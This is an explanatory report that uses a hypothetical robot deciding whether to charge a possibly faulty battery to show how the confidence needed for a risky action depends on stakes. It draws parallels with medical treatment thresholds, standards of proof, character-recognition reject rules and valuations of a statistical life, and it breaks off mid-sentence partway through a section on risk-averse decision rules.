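# How Much Confidence Is Enough Before a Risky Action: The Robot Battery Case

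## The battery case and the terms needed to judge it

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. One of its old questions is how confident an agent should be before taking an action that might do harm. In the case considered here, a robot is low on battery, has a charger within reach, and is 95% confident that charging is safe. If it is right, charging will fill the battery and let it continue its work, but if it is wrong, the battery will explode. The robot can also hold back, which here means not charging now. Is 95% confidence enough for it to plug in?

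The case is invented and deliberately simple, but the danger is real. Many battery packs contain a battery management system, a circuit that monitors the voltage of each cell and stops charging when any cell reaches its maximum. Robohub's *Battery safety and fire handling* mentions cases in which a single bad cell threw off a circuit that was working properly, and a fire or explosion followed. So a robot could run every check it has, find nothing wrong, and still have reason for a few percent of doubt.

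### The standard figures

The damage from an explosion depends on where the charger stands. In the contained version, the robot charges inside a metal box or behind cinder block, the sort of non-combustible area Robohub recommends for charging. An explosion there ruins the battery and a little equipment. In the room version, it burns out a room with nobody inside. In the people version, people are close enough for the blast to kill them.

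| Version | Charging, if safe | Charging, if the battery explodes | Holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contained | +100 | −500 | 0 |
| Room | +100 | −20,000 | 0 |
| People | +100 | −5,000,000 | 0 |

These figures are illustrative, not measured. The unit is arbitrary and only puts a charged battery and a burnt room on one scale. Multiplying every number in the table by ten would not change any decision, because only the proportions matter. An explosion is 5 times as bad as a charge is good in the contained version, 200 times as bad in the room version and 50,000 times as bad in the people version. A reader who thinks the last figure is too low can raise it and repeat the reasoning.

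The zero for holding back is a baseline for measuring the other values, and it doesn't mean that inaction is harmless. In the chapter *Reasoning with Uncertainty* of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, Poole and Mackworth point out that an agent in the world, unlike a gambler who can walk out of the casino, cannot opt out, because doing nothing carries its own risks. If holding back leaves a robot with a flat battery halfway through delivering medicine, that harm should count against holding back. The standard figures omit such harms to keep the arithmetic simple.

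### Credence, expected value and stakes

The 95% in the case is a credence, the probability an agent gives to a claim. The term reflects the view that belief comes in different strengths. Someone can be sure they are alive now, fairly confident they will be alive at the next conference, and less confident that their talk there will go well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls these strengths "degrees of belief" or "credences", and the textbook chapter *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief* gives "degree of confidence" as another name.

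Credences depend on what the agent knows, so two agents can reasonably hold different ones about the same event. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* illustrates this with the toss of a fair die. Alice sees a six and tells Bob only that the number is even, while Chris hears nothing. For that toss, the probability of a six is then 1 for Alice, 1/3 for Bob and 1/6 for Chris. The battery's state is already fixed, like that of the die after it has landed. It is either safe to charge or it isn't, and the robot's 95% measures how strongly its information supports the claim that the battery is safe, not the battery's degree of safety. A technician who has opened the pack and found a swollen cell might give the same claim 30%, and neither would have made a reasoning error.

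Stated confidence is the number that a person or machine reports, and it can be unreliable. A robot might print "95%" whenever its voltage sensor reads normal, just because a programmer once typed that number in. Calibration is how well stated confidence matches how often such claims turn out true, and it has to be checked separately. For now, we will assume that the 95% is the robot's real credence and that the evidence supports it.

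An outcome is one of the ways things can turn out, and each outcome has a probability and a value. Charging has two outcomes here, a good charge and an explosion. Their probabilities must sum to 1, so a credence of 95% in safety brings with it a 5% credence in an explosion. The expected value of an action is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For charging in the contained version that gives

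0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × (−500) = 95 − 25 = 70,

against 0 for holding back. No actual charge is ever worth 70: the robot gains 100 or loses 500. The 70 is roughly the average per charge over a long run of such charges, provided that 95% of them really are safe. An agent that goes by expected value picks the action with the higher figure, so here it charges.

Stakes are what an agent gains if the claim is true and loses if it is false. Only the stakes differ between the three versions. The robot could run the same diagnostics on the same battery and reach the same 95% confidence whether it is beside a metal box or a crowd.

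### Three questions in one

Whether 95% confidence is enough depends on at least three things. The first is how likely charging is to be safe, an estimate that better evidence about cells, sensors and past failures can improve. The second is how bad an error would be. Diagnostics can't determine this, because it depends on who and what is near the charger and how much they matter. The third is what else the robot could do. It may be able to move, wait, or call someone over.

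*Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a 1980 report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, argues that debates over risk become much clearer when participants try to separate issues of fact from issues of value. It adds that a clean separation is often impossible because people's values affect which facts they look for. An owner who cares little about the room may never pay for the test that would reveal a bad batch of cells, and the robot's 95% then partly reflects the owner's indifference. Separating facts from values is still worth attempting, but the separation will probably be incomplete.

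The report also traces many decisions about acceptable risk to how someone defined the problem, including which options they considered. The battery case as posed offers only two options, and an engineer would probably first ask why. A seat-belt example in *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* shows what an agent misses when it settles the factual question too early. A driver who assumes there will be no accident doesn't bother with a seat belt, and one who assumes there will be an accident stays at home. Neither ever wears a belt, though driving with one on is sensible for most people. Similarly, a robot that treats 95% confidence in safety as certainty will plug in wherever it is, and one that treats any doubt as certain danger will never charge. A robot has a reason to carry the battery to the metal box first only if it considers both possibilities.

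The judgement should also include the benefit of charging. In *Acceptable Risk*, Fischhoff (1994) argued that a technology's risks should always be assessed together with its benefits, and rejected the idea that some risks are small enough to ignore whatever the benefits. He also argued that the views of everyone exposed to the risk should count. Counting everyone's views hardly matters in the contained version, because the owner who gains from the charge also pays for the ruined battery. In the people version, bystanders bear the loss and may get nothing from the charge, which is a reason not to let the owner alone decide how large the loss is.

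### Why no single percentage will do

In the contained version, the robot runs a small chance of wrecking a battery in exchange for a good chance of getting back to work. Many owners would accept that risk every day. In the people version, the robot runs the same small chance of killing somebody in exchange for a charge, and almost nobody would accept that. The evidence and the credence are the same in both versions, so if 95% were enough in itself, it would be enough in both.

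The required confidence has to rise with the stakes. A single standard strict enough to protect the people would also stop the robot from charging in the metal box, where there is little to protect, and one relaxed enough to allow that would put the people in danger.

The philosopher Richard Rudner made the same observation about science in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). No evidence ever completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner held that this decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. In his example, we need much more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles is free of defects. He also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required for the claim that the first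 atomic detonation would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had asked themselves the question in that form. Rudner's conclusion about what scientists may accept is contested, but judging the battery case requires only the narrower point that the confidence an agent needs before acting depends on how serious a mistake would be, which is much harder to dispute.

The robot can be wrong in two ways. It can charge when charging is dangerous, or hold back when charging would have been fine. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson dealt with a similar pair of errors in 1933, when they worked out how to design hypothesis tests. *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* recalls Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes a court should need to convict. Neyman and Pearson wrote that whether it is worse to convict an innocent man or acquit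 a guilty one depends on the consequences, such as whether the punishment is death or a fine. Mathematics can show how to control the risk of each error, they wrote, but the investigator must decide how to balance the two.

### The 95% of statistics

A 95% judgement may sound as if it has passed a test because 95% is a respected threshold, largely through its use in statistics. In a significance test, a researcher calculates the p-value, which is how often chance alone would produce a deviation at least as large as the one observed. Fisher (1925) noted that a normally distributed quantity falls more than 1.96 standard deviations from its mean one time in twenty, and called it "convenient" to draw the line for significance there. With the line at two standard deviations, a researcher would follow up a false lead about once in 22 trials, which would waste some work but not cause an explosion.

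The 5% level remained in use. In *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, written for the American Statistical Association, Wasserstein and Lazar retell an exchange that the statistician George Cobb posted to a discussion forum in 2014: colleges teach 0.05 because scientists and journal editors use it, and scientists and editors use it because they were taught it in college. Rudner had already quoted a statistics textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about the 5% level or its usual alternatives, 1% and 0.3%.

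A statistical 95% also applies to a different question from the robot's, which is about a particular case. Neyman and Pearson presented their tests as rules of behaviour that keep a person from being wrong too often in the long run, and said such a rule gives no information about whether the hypothesis is true in a particular case.

Suppose the battery's maker charges a sample of packs, records each one's peak temperature, and publishes a 95% confidence interval for the average. The whole interval lies well below the temperature at which cells catch fire. An engineer then enters "95%" into the robot as its confidence that charging is safe. But the 95% describes the method that produced the interval. As *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains, a published interval either contains the true value or does not. The 95% is how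 often intervals from very many studies would contain the true value, and only if every assumption behind the calculations held. The engineer has also treated a result about the average pack as if it applied to each individual pack, but one bad cell can burn even when the average pack stays cool. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* counts this misreading of intervals among the most common, and *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* warns researchers in those fields against it.

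Data can be used to reach a credence. Greenland and colleagues point to Bayesian intervals, which support a statement like "the true value lies in here with 95% probability" but require further assumptions about which values were plausible before the data came in. Suppose the engineer calculated such an interval properly for this particular battery. The robot would then have a real credence of 95% but still no reason to charge, because the calculation doesn't take the box, the room or the people into account. A threshold for action has to come from the gains and losses of the action. Wasserstein and Lazar accept that practical decisions often require a yes or a no, but they warn against basing business or policy decisions only on whether a p-value passes a threshold.

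The report next covers how to calculate the break-even confidence from those gains and losses, and how the answer changes when a loss cannot be recovered or the robot charges every day. It then covers ways to check the 95% figure and what the robot could do before plugging in. It ends with the dispute over whether high stakes affect belief or only action, and the evidence on whether people and language models follow such a threshold at all.

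## Working out the break-even confidence from gains and losses

To find how much confidence the robot needs, let p be its credence that charging is safe, G the gain from a good charge, and L the loss from an explosion, written as a positive number. Holding back is worth 0. A good charge has probability p and an explosion has probability 1 − p, so the expected value of charging is

pG − (1 − p)L.

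Charging is better on average when this figure is above 0, which means when

pG > (1 − p)L.

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives pG > L − pL. Adding pL to both sides gives p(G + L) > L, and dividing by G + L gives

p > L / (L + G).

The fraction on the right is the break-even confidence, the credence at which charging and holding back are equally good. If the loss from a mistake equals the gain from a success, the break-even is 1/2, so the agent should act whenever success is more likely than not. If the loss is nine times the gain, the break-even is 90%, and at 99 times it is 99%. It stays below 100% for any finite loss, as long as there is something to gain.

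The rule is often easier to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Dividing both sides of pG > (1 − p)L by (1 − p)G gives

p / (1 − p) > L / G.

Confidence of 95% means odds of 0.95/0.05, or 19 to 1, so it is enough only when the loss is at most 19 times the gain. A good charge is worth 100 in the standard figures, so a robot with 95% confidence can risk a loss of up to 1,900.

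### The three versions at 95%

| Version | Loss divided by gain | Break-even confidence | Highest acceptable chance of an explosion | Expected value of charging at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contained | 5 | 83.3% | 1 in 6 | +70 |
| Room | 200 | 99.5% | 1 in 201 | −905 |
| People | 50,000 | 99.998% | 1 in 50,001 | −249,905 |

The robot should charge in the metal box version but not in the other two. In the room version, the expected value is 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 20,000, or 95 − 1,000. In the people version, it is 95 − 250,000.

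The 95% chance of a good charge adds 95 to the expected value in every version, and even certainty would add only 100. The 5% chance of an explosion subtracts 5% of the damage, which comes to 25 in the box, 1,000 in the room and 250,000 near people. The robot can't ignore a 5% chance, because the damage isn't capped at 100 as the gain is. Over twenty charges in the room, the robot should expect about nineteen good ones, worth 1,900 together, and one fire doing 20,000 in damage.

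More confidence helps, but the robot needs a lot more of it. At 99% the robot has removed four fifths of its doubt, and charging in the room still has an expected value of 99 − 200 = −101. Near people, even 99.9% confidence leaves it at about −4,900. Rearranging the formula shows why. The expected value of charging equals (G + L) multiplied by the robot's credence minus the break-even confidence, so each percentage point of credence adds 6 to the expected value in the box, 201 in the room and 50,001 near people.

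### When holding back also does harm

When waiting does harm, holding back is no longer worth 0. The general case has four payoffs, because the agent may act or hold back, and the claim may be true or false. Let U1 be the value of acting when the claim is true, U2 the value of acting when it is false, U3 the value of holding back when it is true and U4 the value of holding back when it is false. Acting is better on average when

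pU1 + (1 − p)U2 > pU3 + (1 − p)U4,

and collecting the terms gives

p(U1 − U3) > (1 − p)(U4 − U2).

This is the earlier inequality with G = U1 − U3 and L = U4 − U2. The gain is how much better acting is than holding back when the claim is true. The loss is how much worse acting is than holding back when the claim is false. The break-even confidence is therefore still L/(L + G), or in full

(U4 − U2) / ((U4 − U2) + (U1 − U3)).

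Suppose the robot is holding a patient above a bed when its battery runs low, with a charging cable in reach. An explosion would kill the patient, so the people version applies. But if the robot doesn't charge, it will run flat and drop the patient. If we value that harm at 300,000, whether or not the battery would have exploded, U3 and U4 are both −300,000. The gain from charging is now 100 + 300,000 = 300,100, and the loss is 5,000,000 − 300,000 = 4,700,000. The break-even confidence falls from 99.998% to 94.0%, so 95% confidence is just enough to justify charging.

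Comparing the options directly gives the same answer, since charging has an expected value of −249,905 and holding back has a value of −300,000. Charging is still a very bad option, and a designer should want the robot to have a third option, such as lowering the patient while it still has power. If the fall would do less than 249,905 of harm, the robot should hold back.

The formula uses only differences between payoffs, so adding 1,000 to all four doesn't change the result. Dividing one payoff by another, however, gives a meaningless number. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (1996), an article on criminal trials, compares utilities with temperatures in this respect. Ratios of temperatures make sense on the Kelvin scale because it starts from a true zero, but nobody is likely to find a true zero for how good or bad an outcome is. In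 the patient example, someone who divided the explosion's 5,000,000 by the charge's 100 would still get a break-even of 99.998% and would let the patient fall.

According to the article, sometimes no threshold exists. A jury that thought it better to convict an innocent defendant than to acquit him would convict at any probability of guilt. If letting the patient fall were worse than an explosion, the robot should charge however dangerous the battery seemed. If the robot's battery were already full, it should never charge. A break-even confidence between 0 and 1 exists only when acting is better than not acting if the claim is true, and worse if it is false.

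### A check on the general formula

*Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (Ganguly and Křetínský, 2026) includes an example that offers a check, because its safe option has a value other than 0. An agent has to cross a bridge without knowing whether conditions are benign or adversarial. Sprinting subtracts 1 from its reward, and crawling subtracts 20. Reaching the other side adds 100, and falling subtracts 1,000. Crawling always succeeds, but sprinting succeeds only in benign conditions. Sprinting therefore yields 99 in benign conditions and −1,001 in adversarial ones, while crawling yields 80 in both.

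Crawling is this agent's cautious option. If conditions are benign, sprinting gains 99 − 80 = 19 over crawling. If they are adversarial, sprinting loses 80 + 1,001 = 1,081 relative to crawling. The break-even confidence is 1,081/(1,081 + 19) = 1,081/1,100, or about 98.3%, which matches the paper's figure. An agent 95% confident of benign conditions should still crawl, because sprinting would be worth 44 on average and crawling 80.

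Ganguly and Křetínský reached 98.3% with a longer calculation. Their agent imagines an opponent that moves some of the probability from success to a fall. The less sure the agent is about the conditions, the more probability the opponent can move. At 99% confidence, this lowers the value of sprinting from 88 to 26.4 and the value of crawling from 80 to 18.4. Both drop by 61.6, so sprinting is still worth 8 more than crawling and the threshold does not change.

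Ganguly and Křetínský note that the penalties cancel only because both actions face the same one. Penalising crawling at all is a little odd, since a crawl always gets across. Under their equations, penalising only the sprint would raise the threshold to about 99.8%. The simple formula therefore gives the right threshold for an agent that decides by expected value, but an agent that is extra cautious about the risky option would need more confidence.

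### The same rule in medicine

In 1975 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a version of this rule for doctors who must decide whether to treat a patient without being sure of the diagnosis. The claim is that the patient has the disease, and the action is to treat. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate the probability of disease above which a doctor should treat as

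Pt = 1 / (1 + B/H).

The benefit of treating someone who has the disease is B = U1 − U3, and the harm of treating someone who doesn't is H = U4 − U2. Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by H gives H/(H + B), which is the battery formula with harm as the loss and benefit as the gain.

Benefits and harms have to be in the same unit to be compared. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* uses money. It multiplies the years of healthy life that a treatment adds or takes away by what the decision-maker would pay for one such year. It then subtracts the price of the treatment from the benefit and adds it to the harm, because treating a healthy patient costs money too. If plugging in wore out an expensive connector, the robot's owner would have to do the same, subtracting the cost of the wear from the benefit of a good charge and adding it to the harm of a bad one.

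A doctor's threshold for treatment can be far below 50%. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* gives the example of a doctor who treats everyone with at least a 5% risk of disease. That threshold makes sense if leaving the disease untreated is 19 times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily. The ratio is reversed for the robot with a loss of 1,900. Acting wrongly is 19 times as bad as failing to act, so the robot needs 95% confidence.

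Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that it is easy, with either formula, to mistakenly count a probability twice by letting the value of an outcome depend on it. In their example of recurrent blood clots, the diagnosis is the same event that the treatment is meant to prevent. A doctor can end up using the risk of a clot both as the probability of disease and as part of the harm of leaving it untreated.

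An engineer could make a similar mistake with the room by reducing the loss to account for the chance of a fire. L has to be the damage done if the battery does explode, which is 20,000. If the engineer multiplies that by the 1 in 20 chance of a fire, L becomes 1,000, the break-even confidence comes out at 90.9%, and the robot plugs in. This applies the 5% twice, once to shrink the loss and again in comparing 95% with the threshold.

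Pauker and Kassirer's rule assumes that the doctor must decide whether to treat using only the evidence already available. Their later paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), adds thresholds for when to run a test first.

### Reasonable doubt

In 1968 John Kaplan proposed the same reasoning for juries in the *Stanford Law Review*. Ligertwood, in *The Uncertainty of Proof*, sets out the derivation. Let P be the probability that the defendant is guilty, Dg the harm of acquitting a guilty person and Di the harm of convicting an innocent one. The jury should convict when

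P × Dg > (1 − P) × Di,

and solving for P gives

P > 1 / (1 + Dg/Di).

The gain from convicting is that a guilty person isn't acquitted, and the loss is that an innocent person is convicted. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 1/2, which resembles the "balance of probabilities" that courts require in most civil cases. If convicting an innocent person is ten times worse than acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%.

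The ratio of ten comes from the eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote that "it is better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer." Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2020) find it curious that courts readily endorse such ratios but refuse to define the standard of proof as a number. *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt* proposes treating the ratios as judges' estimates of how much worse it is to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one, then calculating a threshold from them and telling jurors the percentage.

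Blackstone's sentence, however, is about how many errors of each kind a court makes, while Kaplan's formula uses how bad each error is. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* argues that many writers have confused the two. A 91% threshold can produce any ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions, depending on how many defendants are guilty and how well juries can tell the guilty from the innocent.

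Suppose a jury is 95% sure of the guilt of 900 defendants and 5% sure of the guilt of another 100, and that both figures are accurate. With a threshold of 91%, it convicts the 900, of whom 45 are innocent, and acquits the 100, of whom 5 are guilty. The jury convicts nine innocent people for every guilty person it acquits, even though every conviction meets the threshold. The battery's break-even confidence doesn't determine the ratio of errors either, so a loss five times the gain doesn't mean that a robot in the metal box will miss five safe charges for every explosion.

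Kaplan did not want judges to give jurors a numerical threshold for conviction. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13: Kaplan, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process"* lists two of his reasons. Telling jurors to convict if they are more than 99.5% sure of guilt would sound like permission to convict one innocent person in 200, and the right figure would vary with the crime and the defendant.

Ligertwood sees that variation as a reason to keep the formula out of criminal trials altogether. He describes a man accused of one of a series of burglaries. If the man committed them all, acquitting him would be very harmful, and a jury might decide that convicting him by mistake would matter little because he has a bad record, no job and no family to support. The formula could then justify convicting him on slight evidence. Ligertwood objects that a criminal jury's task is to find out whether the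 accused did it, and that the standard of proof is fixed. He sees more room for the formula in civil cases, because some Australian judges have required stronger proof when a finding would have more serious consequences.

The burglary example is a good objection to letting jurors set Dg and Di as they like, but it has less force in the robot's case. A trial decides whether to hold someone responsible for a past act, and the accused can reasonably demand that how useful he is to others not affect the verdict. Charging a battery doesn't blame anyone, and the only reason for caution is its consequences.

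### Machines that may decline to answer

A machine that reads printed characters faces a similar choice when a letter is smudged. It can guess, or it can reject the character and leave it to someone else. Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, treated this as minimising expected risk, with the consequences of each decision weighted in advance. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rejection rule and how the error rate depends on the rejection rate.

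*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives Chow's rule for a choice between two labels. A correct label has a loss of 0, a wrong label has a loss of 1, and a rejection, which means choosing neither label, has a loss of c, which is less than 1/2. The machine should choose the positive label if its probability is above 1 − c, choose the negative label if that probability is below c, and reject in between. If c is 0.2, the machine should choose a label only when that label's probability is above 80%.

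This too follows from the four-payoff formula. Compared with rejecting, a correct label gains c and a wrong one loses an extra 1 − c. With G = c and L = 1 − c, the break-even confidence is (1 − c)/(1 − c + c) = 1 − c. So if passing a letter to a clerk is a twentieth as bad as misreading it, a character reader should label the letter only when its confidence is at least 95%.

Under Chow's rule, a machine's probability estimate doesn't have to be exact, but it must fall on the correct side of the threshold. The robot at the metal box is 95% sure, but it would make the same choice at any confidence above 83.3%. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance of errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes.

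### When the loss is a rough guess

To use the formula, the robot's owner has to estimate the loss, L, and may have little to base the estimate on. The highest acceptable chance of an explosion is G/(L + G), where G is the gain. This is close to G/L when the loss is much larger than the gain, so an owner who underestimates such a loss by a factor of ten will accept about ten times too much risk.

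That error doesn't always change the decision, because at 95% confidence the decision depends only on whether the loss is above or below 1,900. The table shows what happens if the true loss could be anywhere from a tenth of the standard figure to ten times as much.

| Version | Range of possible loss | Break-even confidence | Expected value of charging at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contained | 50 to 5,000 | 33.3% to 98.0% | +92.5 to −155 |
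| Room | 2,000 to 200,000 | 95.2% to 99.95% | −5 to −9,905 |
| People | 500,000 to 50,000,000 | 99.98% to 99.9998% | −24,905 to −2,499,905 |

Near people, the robot should hold back across the whole range, so the owner needn't refine the estimate. The same is true in the room, though only just at the lower end. A better estimate could change the answer only in the metal box, where the least is at stake. Pauker and Kassirer recommended this kind of check. According to Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi, in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, they held that a doctor could use their method without exact values by varying the benefits, costs and probabilities to see whether the conclusion changed.

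The owner can also start with a level of confidence and work back to the losses that would justify acting. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, argue that Pauker and Kassirer's method has seen limited use because it requires a number for every loss. They propose calculating (1 − p)/p, where p is the probability of disease, and asking whether failing to treat is at least that many times worse than treating needlessly.

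Nixon and colleagues give the example of a woman who comes to hospital with chest pain and is found to have bacteria in her urine but no symptoms of an infection. She has about a 6% chance of developing symptoms, so antibiotics are worthwhile only if leaving her untreated would be about 16 times worse than treating her unnecessarily. After considering the effects on her health, public health and cost, they conclude that it wouldn't be that much worse, and recommend waiting to see if symptoms appear. They reach this conclusion without having to put a number on the harm from antibiotic resistance.

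The robot's owner likewise has to judge whether an explosion in the box would be more than 19 times as bad as a charge is good. An owner who can't tell whether the loss would be 300 or 900 can still let the robot charge, because both figures are less than 19 times the gain.

If the range really does run from 50 to 5,000, the owner should use the mean of the possible losses, weighted by how likely each one is, because the expected value of charging falls in a straight line as L rises. Suppose losses of 50, 500 and 5,000 seem equally likely. Their mean is 1,850, which makes charging worth only +2.5. Using the middle loss of 500 instead would make charging seem worth +70, and the robot would be too willing to charge. The largest loss supplies nine tenths of the mean, so even a slightly higher probability for it would be a reason to hold back.

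We can use the same three losses to calculate the value of a better estimate. If the true loss is 5,000 and the robot charges anyway, it does 155 worse on average than if it had held back. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which applies the same threshold to language models, calls this kind of shortfall regret. An owner who found out the true loss beforehand, perhaps just by looking up the price of the equipment in the box, could let the robot charge when the loss was 50 or 500 and stop it when the loss was 5,000. That would raise the average value of the decision from 2.5 to about 54, a gain of roughly half the value of a battery charge.

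## Weighing a loss that cannot be made good

If the contents of the metal box are destroyed, the owner can buy another battery and voltmeter and be back where they started, so the replacement price is a fair measure of the loss. Money cannot bring back a bystander who dies, or replace the only copies of a family's letters if they are in the room when it burns. The standard figures still assign 5,000,000 to the loss in the version where people are at risk, and the break-even formula uses that number in the same way as the 500 for the box. Anyone relying on the formula needs to know where such a number could come from, and whether multiplying it by the probability of the loss gives the loss enough weight.

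A loss can be greater because it is permanent. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when people expect to learn more later, an action nobody can undo carries a hidden loss, because it removes the chance to use what they learn. If the letters burn today, nobody can give them to a museum that asks for them next year. L should include the value of being able to make such choices later, which an item's price usually leaves out.

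### A fire at a charger

In February 2019, fire destroyed a warehouse in Andover, England, where the online grocer Ocado used more than 500 robots to collect customers' shopping. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019) traces the fire to electrical arcing at 1.41 am, while a robot was charging. BBC News' *Ocado warehouse fire in Andover started by electrical fault* reports that a fault in the charging unit set fire to the robot's plastic lid.

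The building's safeguards did not work as planned. The air-sampling system missed the fire, and an engineer noticed it only after about half an hour. Staff tried to put it out themselves, switched the sprinklers off for five minutes, and called the fire service an hour after ignition. The fire burned for four days, nearby residents had to leave their homes, and the building was a total loss.

Ocado Group's *Final Results* (2020) put the costs at £111.8 million, including written-off assets, and the company also lost about a tenth of its sales capacity. If the robot's battery cost £1,000, a guess to give a sense of scale, the loss was more than 100,000 times that.

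The contained version of the battery case assumes that the metal box holds. If the box fails during an explosion, the room burns and the loss is 20,000 rather than 500. If it fails in one explosion in a hundred, the average loss from an explosion is 0.99 × 500 + 0.01 × 20,000 = 695, and the break-even confidence rises from 83.3% to 87.4%. If it fails in one in ten, the average loss is 2,450 and the break-even confidence is 96.1%, so 95% confidence is no longer enough. At 95% confidence, the robot should stop using the box if it fails in more than about 7% of explosions.

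Money repaired much of the damage at Andover. Ocado's insurers accepted its claim, and the company rebuilt the warehouse. About 370 people had lost their jobs, but BBC News' *Ocado warehouse fire* reported when the new building opened that many of them had come back. If the fire had killed one of them, no insurance payment could have reversed the death.

### The value of a statistical life

Governments have to weigh deaths against money when they decide, for example, whether to build a safer road junction. Many use the value of a statistical life, which is the total that a group of people would pay for small reductions in risk that add up to one fewer expected death. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate and Governmental Risk Decisions*, gives the example of 10,000 people who each face a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying. If each would pay $900 to remove the risk, together they would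 pay $9 million to prevent one expected death. Most American estimates are based on how much extra employers pay for more dangerous jobs. The March 2026 version of the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) puts the value at $14.2 million.

If the loss of 5,000,000 in the people version stands for one death at $14.2 million, each unit is worth $2.84 and a battery charge is worth $284. That might be right for a robot whose whole shift depends on the charge, but it is high for an ordinary robot. If the charge is worth only $5, a death is 2.84 million times as bad as the charge is good, and the highest acceptable chance of killing someone falls from 1 in 50,001 to about 1 in 2.8 million. The standard figures are therefore probably too lenient for most robots.

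The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) explains that the value of a statistical life, despite its name, measures the value of reducing risk, not of life as such. It assumes that what people will pay rises in proportion to the risk, so someone who would pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk would pay $5,000 to remove one five times as large. It warns that this assumption fails when the payment becomes a substantial part of a person's income. A 5% risk is 500 times as large as 1 in 10,000. At $14.2 million per statistical life, a person beside the charger would have to pay $710,000 to remove it, which most people could not do. Britain's equivalent, the value of a prevented fatality, also covers only small changes in risk, as Moore and Bateman note in a review for the UK government.

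Adding up the compensation that would satisfy everyone exposed to a project's risks raises a different difficulty. In *Trying to value a life*, the philosopher John Broome objected that this replaces a death with a collection of risks of death. Suppose a project will certainly kill one of 10,000 people. While nobody knows which one, each might accept a modest payment, and the total is finite. Once the victim is known, perhaps no sum would be enough, so the project's cost becomes infinite although it still kills one person. Broome thought it would be wrong to reject an extremely beneficial project automatically on that ground. *How to value a person's life* compares money used this way to a measuring rod that keeps changing length, because the value of a risk is proportional to its probability but the compensation people demand is not.

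An owner can still enter $14.2 million in the formula as the weight for a death. The number is then a decision about how much a death should count, and it does not predict what anyone would accept to take a 5% chance of dying.

The measure also depends on income, because richer people can pay more for safety. Viscusi cites a review in which the median estimate was about $7 million for the United States and $1.4 million for India. An owner who applied such estimates locally would let the robot run five times the risk of killing someone in India as in the United States. The US Department of Transportation avoids the problem within the country by using one figure for everyone, whatever their age or income. In *The Value of Life in the Social Cost of Carbon*, Broome criticises the US Environmental Protection Agency for valuing lives by what people will pay without weighting the amounts for inequality.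 The estimates also largely omit the loss to family and friends, because they start from what people would pay for their own safety.

### Asking for more than a good average

Even if we can put an acceptable figure on the loss, someone might want more than a favourable average before risking it. In the earlier bet, which gains 100 with a good charge and loses 1,900 with an explosion, the expected-value rule requires 95% confidence, and several other well-known rules require more.

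One of them goes back to the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, who suggested in 1738 that the value of money grows with the logarithm of a person's total wealth. Doubling someone's wealth is then equally good whether they start with 1,000 or 1,000,000. Read the 100 and the 1,900 as money, and suppose the robot's owner has 2,000 in all. A good charge raises this to 2,100 and an explosion cuts it to 100. The owner should let the robot charge when

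p ln 2,100 + (1 − p) ln 100 > ln 2,000.

Subtracting ln 100 from both sides gives p ln 21 > ln 20, and so

p > ln 20 / ln 21 = 2.9957 / 3.0445 = 98.4%.

At 95% confidence, letting the robot charge is as bad for this owner as losing about 197 for certain.

The rule is attractive because it adjusts to how well the owner could recover. An explosion would take 95% of this owner's money, including whatever might have paid for repairs. An owner with 20,000 could absorb the same loss and would need only 95.2% confidence. As the owner's wealth falls towards 1,900, the required confidence rises to 100%. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so under this rule an owner who might lose everything should refuse, however large the gain or small the risk. If the loss is greater than the owner's wealth, as it would be in the room version, the formula gives no answer. It is also a poor guide to a stranger's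 death, which does not reduce the owner's wealth unless a court makes the owner pay. If the 1,900 already measures how bad the loss is, rather than the money lost, applying the logarithm counts the badness twice.

The philosopher Lara Buchak proposed a different kind of caution in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). Her rule leaves the values of the outcomes alone and changes the weight of the probabilities. An agent starts from the worst outcome, then adds the possible improvement multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of getting the improvement and r is a function that expresses the agent's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², a 95% chance of improvement counts as only 0.95² = 0.9025. The worst outcome of the bet is −1,900 and a good charge is 2,000 better, so the robot should charge when

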